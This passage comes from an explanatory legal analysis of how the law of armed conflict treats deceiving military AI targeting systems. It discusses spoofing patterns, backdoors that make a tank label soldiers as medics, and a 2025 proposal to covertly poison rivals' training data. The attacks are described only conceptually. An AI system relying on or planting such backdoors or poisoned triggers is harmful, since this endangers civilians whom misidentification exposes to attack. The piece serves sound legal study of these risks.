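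That view would have an odd result if applied to targeting data. Suppose the deployer's database wrongly lists a clinic as a weapons store, and a deceiver independently puts a patterned sheet on the clinic's roof. If the sheet triggered the strike, the deployer could argue that its neglected database had harmed nobody. The better test is whether a feasible check would have stopped the strike. Looking at a recent photograph might have revealed both the database error and the sheet.

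### The Oslo Manual and contested control

The Oslo Manual, which a group of international experts published in 2020, offers another way to divide responsibility. It isn't binding law. It says that a person who takes over a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. Most deceptions of AI give the deceiver only partial influence, and for that the Manual distinguishes three situations, as Kwik sets them out:

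- The intruder knowingly or intentionally directs the weapon at a target of their choice, and becomes responsible for the consequences.
- The intruder intends the weapon to hit civilians or to strike indiscriminately, and again becomes responsible.
- The intruder only foresees that the weapon will strike indiscriminately. This may breach the duties of care in Articles 57(1) and 58(c), but the attacker's duties appear to stay with the deployer.

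Kwik disagrees with the Manual about the third situation and would give the deceiver an attacker's duties there too, because a deployer often can't see the manipulation until the weapon fires. If only the deployer has to take precautions, nobody will take them. The deceiver knows about the pattern and can choose not to use it near a market.

This argument is strong when the deceiver prepares a pattern weeks in advance, but weaker for emergency defence. A crew that blinds an incoming missile with smoke may foresee that the missile could land on houses, and Kwik's approach might then require the crew to weigh the harm to civilians in the few seconds before impact. William Boothby, a specialist in the law of targeting, calls such a defence a "parry". In his view, someone who merely deflects a weapon from its intended target doesn't become the attacker, because they aren't trying to use the weapon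 as their own.

Sometimes both sides are fighting for control of a weapon when it hits. The Oslo Manual says that responsibility in such cases "may be impossible to attribute to either". CCDCOE describes a case in which one state launches a missile at a military target in another, the second state tries to hack the missile, and it crashes into a neighbourhood there. Nobody can establish which state had control at the last moment when either could have prevented the crash.

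According to CCDCOE, at least one state may still be responsible. The hacking state may have been able to predict that a struggle for control of the missile would endanger its own people, and the launching state may have failed to secure the missile. Investigators can examine both earlier decisions even if they can't establish what happened in the final seconds.

A similar problem could arise with drone swarms. A deceiver might insert a few drones that send false messages to the rest, but the swarm's behaviour depends on so many interactions that neither side could predict the result. Kwik acknowledges in the 2024 Lieber Institute article that such a case is hard to fit into the framework, which depends on what the deceiver could foresee, because the deceiver may be unable to foresee anything.

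### Soldiers made to look like medical staff

In the second case, the deceiver's soldiers wear sunglasses that make an autonomous tank label them as medical staff. The tank holds its fire, and the soldiers walk up to it. Whether this is perfidy depends first on what they do next.

If the people who fooled the software only walk past, nobody has died and they haven't broken Article 37. Nor do they break it by blowing up the tank when it has no crew, because the article protects people, not equipment. If they use the opening to kill the deployer's soldiers, they have caused the kind of harm the article covers. The remaining question is whether fooling only software counts as inviting and betraying an enemy's trust.

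What the deceiver knew also matters. Someone who planted a backdoor to make a tank's AI label soldiers as "medical staff" chose that label. If the deceiver instead found a pattern that works by testing the system from outside, they may know only that the tank doesn't shoot, not whether its AI labelled the soldiers as medics, as trees or as nothing at all. Perfidy requires intent to abuse legal protection, which is much easier to show in the first case.

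The rule on emblems is wider in one way, since it applies even if nobody gets hurt, but it covers only recognised signs. A false red cross on a truck breaks the rule even if only a drone's camera detects it. A pattern that looks meaningless to people probably doesn't break the rule, even if it makes a detector classify the truck as an ambulance. The ICRC's planned digital emblem could narrow this gap if states extended the rule to cover that emblem.

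Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, discuss a deceiver who changes the enemy's targeting database so that a military headquarters appears as a hospital. They think this is perfidy only if the headquarters is directly involved in operations to kill, injure or capture the enemy. Disguising a supply headquarters this way might break no rule unless the database marks hospitals with a picture of the protected emblem. They compare this to a soldier impersonating ICRC staff. Wearing a false ICRC armband is unlawful, but merely claiming to be from the ICRC to look around a prison camp may technically be lawful.

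An attacker can also pretend to be the deployer's own troops. In CCDCOE's example, a hacker swaps the two armies' symbols on a tracking system, and pilots call off an air strike because they fear hitting their own side. The swap isn't perfidy, because the law of war gives soldiers no protection from friendly fire. Lawyers disagree about whether it misuses the enemy's emblems.

A deceiver could also let the system identify soldiers correctly but make it detect dozens of nonexistent civilians around them, so that it cancels the strike as disproportionate. This resembles using human shields, which Article 51(7) forbids. Kwik is inclined to think the deception is lawful because no real civilians are in danger, but accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

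### Whether a machine can be the victim of perfidy

Article 37 covers acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary to lead him to believe" that the law protects someone. Software has neither confidence nor beliefs. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read the article as referring to a human being, since a machine merely carries out its programming. Some of the experts CCDCOE cites agree. This reading follows the wording, which matters especially if courts are to punish people for breaking the rule. It also allows ordinary electronic warfare, which has always involved fooling sensors.

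Other experts think that gaining the confidence of an enemy's computer is enough for perfidy. CCDCOE tests both views with the example of a hacker who poses as a medical provider to a commander's insulin pump and delivers a fatal overdose without fooling any person. If perfidy requires gaining a person's confidence, the killing doesn't qualify, even though the hacker abused a protected medical role.

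By June 2026 Kwik, White and Velenczei were arguing for the broader reading for deliberate deception. They describe a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The deployer's software labels the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then releases drones that kill people. They argue that the legal test should be what the software does. In their view, if it holds back an otherwise lawful attack because a signal indicates protection, it has relied on that signal for legal purposes, as a soldier would. The intention still has to come from the people who designed or used the deceptive system.

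White and colleagues' best argument concerns incentives. Suppose one system holds fire for 99 of every 100 vehicles that send a medical signal, and a cruder one for only 60. A false signal would then work 99 per cent of the time against the first system and 60 per cent against the second, so the system that better protects medical vehicles is easier to exploit. If the deployer switches to the cruder one, 40 of every 100 real ambulances lose their protection instead of one. White and colleagues call this a "compliance paradox". If the law allowed the deception, armies would have a reason to build systems that ignore medical signals.

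A ban would not remove the paradox, because a deceiver willing to break the law could still send the signal. But it would make the conduct punishable and give honest armies a reason not to copy it. White and colleagues also warn that a trick that works on one system can be repeated across a whole fleet.

The broader reading also has difficulties. A deceiver might send a signal that sounds like random noise but that the deployer's model happens to associate with medical convoys. White and colleagues would call this perfidy if the deceiver designed the noise for that purpose. They admit that perfidy is hard to distinguish from electronic warfare, and that a state could claim the deception was an unforeseen result of its system's learning. They do not resolve what should happen when a system discovers such a trick without anyone intending it.

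The dispute often matters less for decision-support systems. If an officer sees "ambulance" on a screen and cancels a strike, the deceiver has fooled a person as well as a model, which makes perfidy easier to argue. But if the software filters out everything it labels as medical, the officer never sees the vehicle and forms no belief about it. Under the narrow reading, the legality of the deception would then depend on how the deployer designed its display. That is a good reason to prefer the broader reading, at least when the deceiver deliberately fakes protected status to kill.

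### A proposal to poison rivals' data

In 2025, the Lieber Institute published a proposal by Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity. Conti wants the United States to covertly poison the training data of rivals such as China and Russia before a war begins, so that their models misidentify American equipment. American law allows this kind of covert action if the president approves it and notifies Congress.

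Poisoning has plausible advantages. It may take far less effort than finding and removing the poisoned data, and if a drone can't recognise American vehicles, the soldiers inside may escape attack. Civilians might even benefit if a rival stops trusting its targeting software and goes back to human judgement.

Conti also recognises that a poisoned model could misidentify something and cause physical destruction, that a rival could blame Washington for the resulting civilian deaths, and that other states could poison American models in return. To reduce these risks, Conti would target only military systems and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Because the law of war applies in armed conflict, Conti would follow its principles in peacetime as a matter of policy, not legal obligation.

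The published experiments do not show the precision those safeguards require. TNO's poisoned detectors often mislabelled clean pictures, and Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can spread a trigger's effect to kinds of image that nobody poisoned. The United States could not control what clean data a rival added later, and could not easily test the finished model.

Even a small side effect of data poisoning could be serious. If a rival's system examined 50,000 civilian vehicles a month and the poisoning raised its false-positive rate by 0.2 percentage points, it would wrongly flag 100 more of them as targets. If reviewers approved a tenth of those flags, ten more civilian vehicles would come under attack each month, in places the poisoner couldn't predict.

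That uncertainty also weakens the legal protection of civilians. Under Kwik's framework, the poisoning might be too remote from any particular harm to count as an attack, in which case the poisoner wouldn't have to assess proportionality. The rival can't take precautions against a fault it doesn't know about. Conti expects some rivals to keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroys things. If they did, civilians wouldn't benefit from the loss of trust in it.

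If it worked as designed, a backdoor that only hides American vehicles would be less dangerous than poisoned data that causes all kinds of errors. But the country that planted it would need good evidence that the trigger had no effect on civilian objects, and Conti's proposal includes no test that could provide that evidence. On present evidence, the risk to civilians is a strong argument against the proposal.

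### What international texts say about manipulated data

On 21 November 2026, the states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. States will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding. The November decision creates no rule on manipulated data, because the experts have not yet drafted the substantive provisions.

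JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others were able to block negotiations on a binding treaty because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

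Existing law clearly governs some deceptions, such as a deliberate attempt to get a hospital bombed. It is least clear when the deceiver foresees harm without intending it, or fools only a machine. A new instrument could settle those points, but it is doubtful that it will cover software like Maven. The provisional definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it would fall outside that definition.

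Earlier UN texts mention the problem briefly. In 2019 the same expert group agreed that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and "data spoofing". The principle does not cover the duties of those who deceive the weapons. In July 2025 a separate UN working group on digital security recognised the need to protect AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN talks. Neither text forbids states from poisoning each other's military training data.
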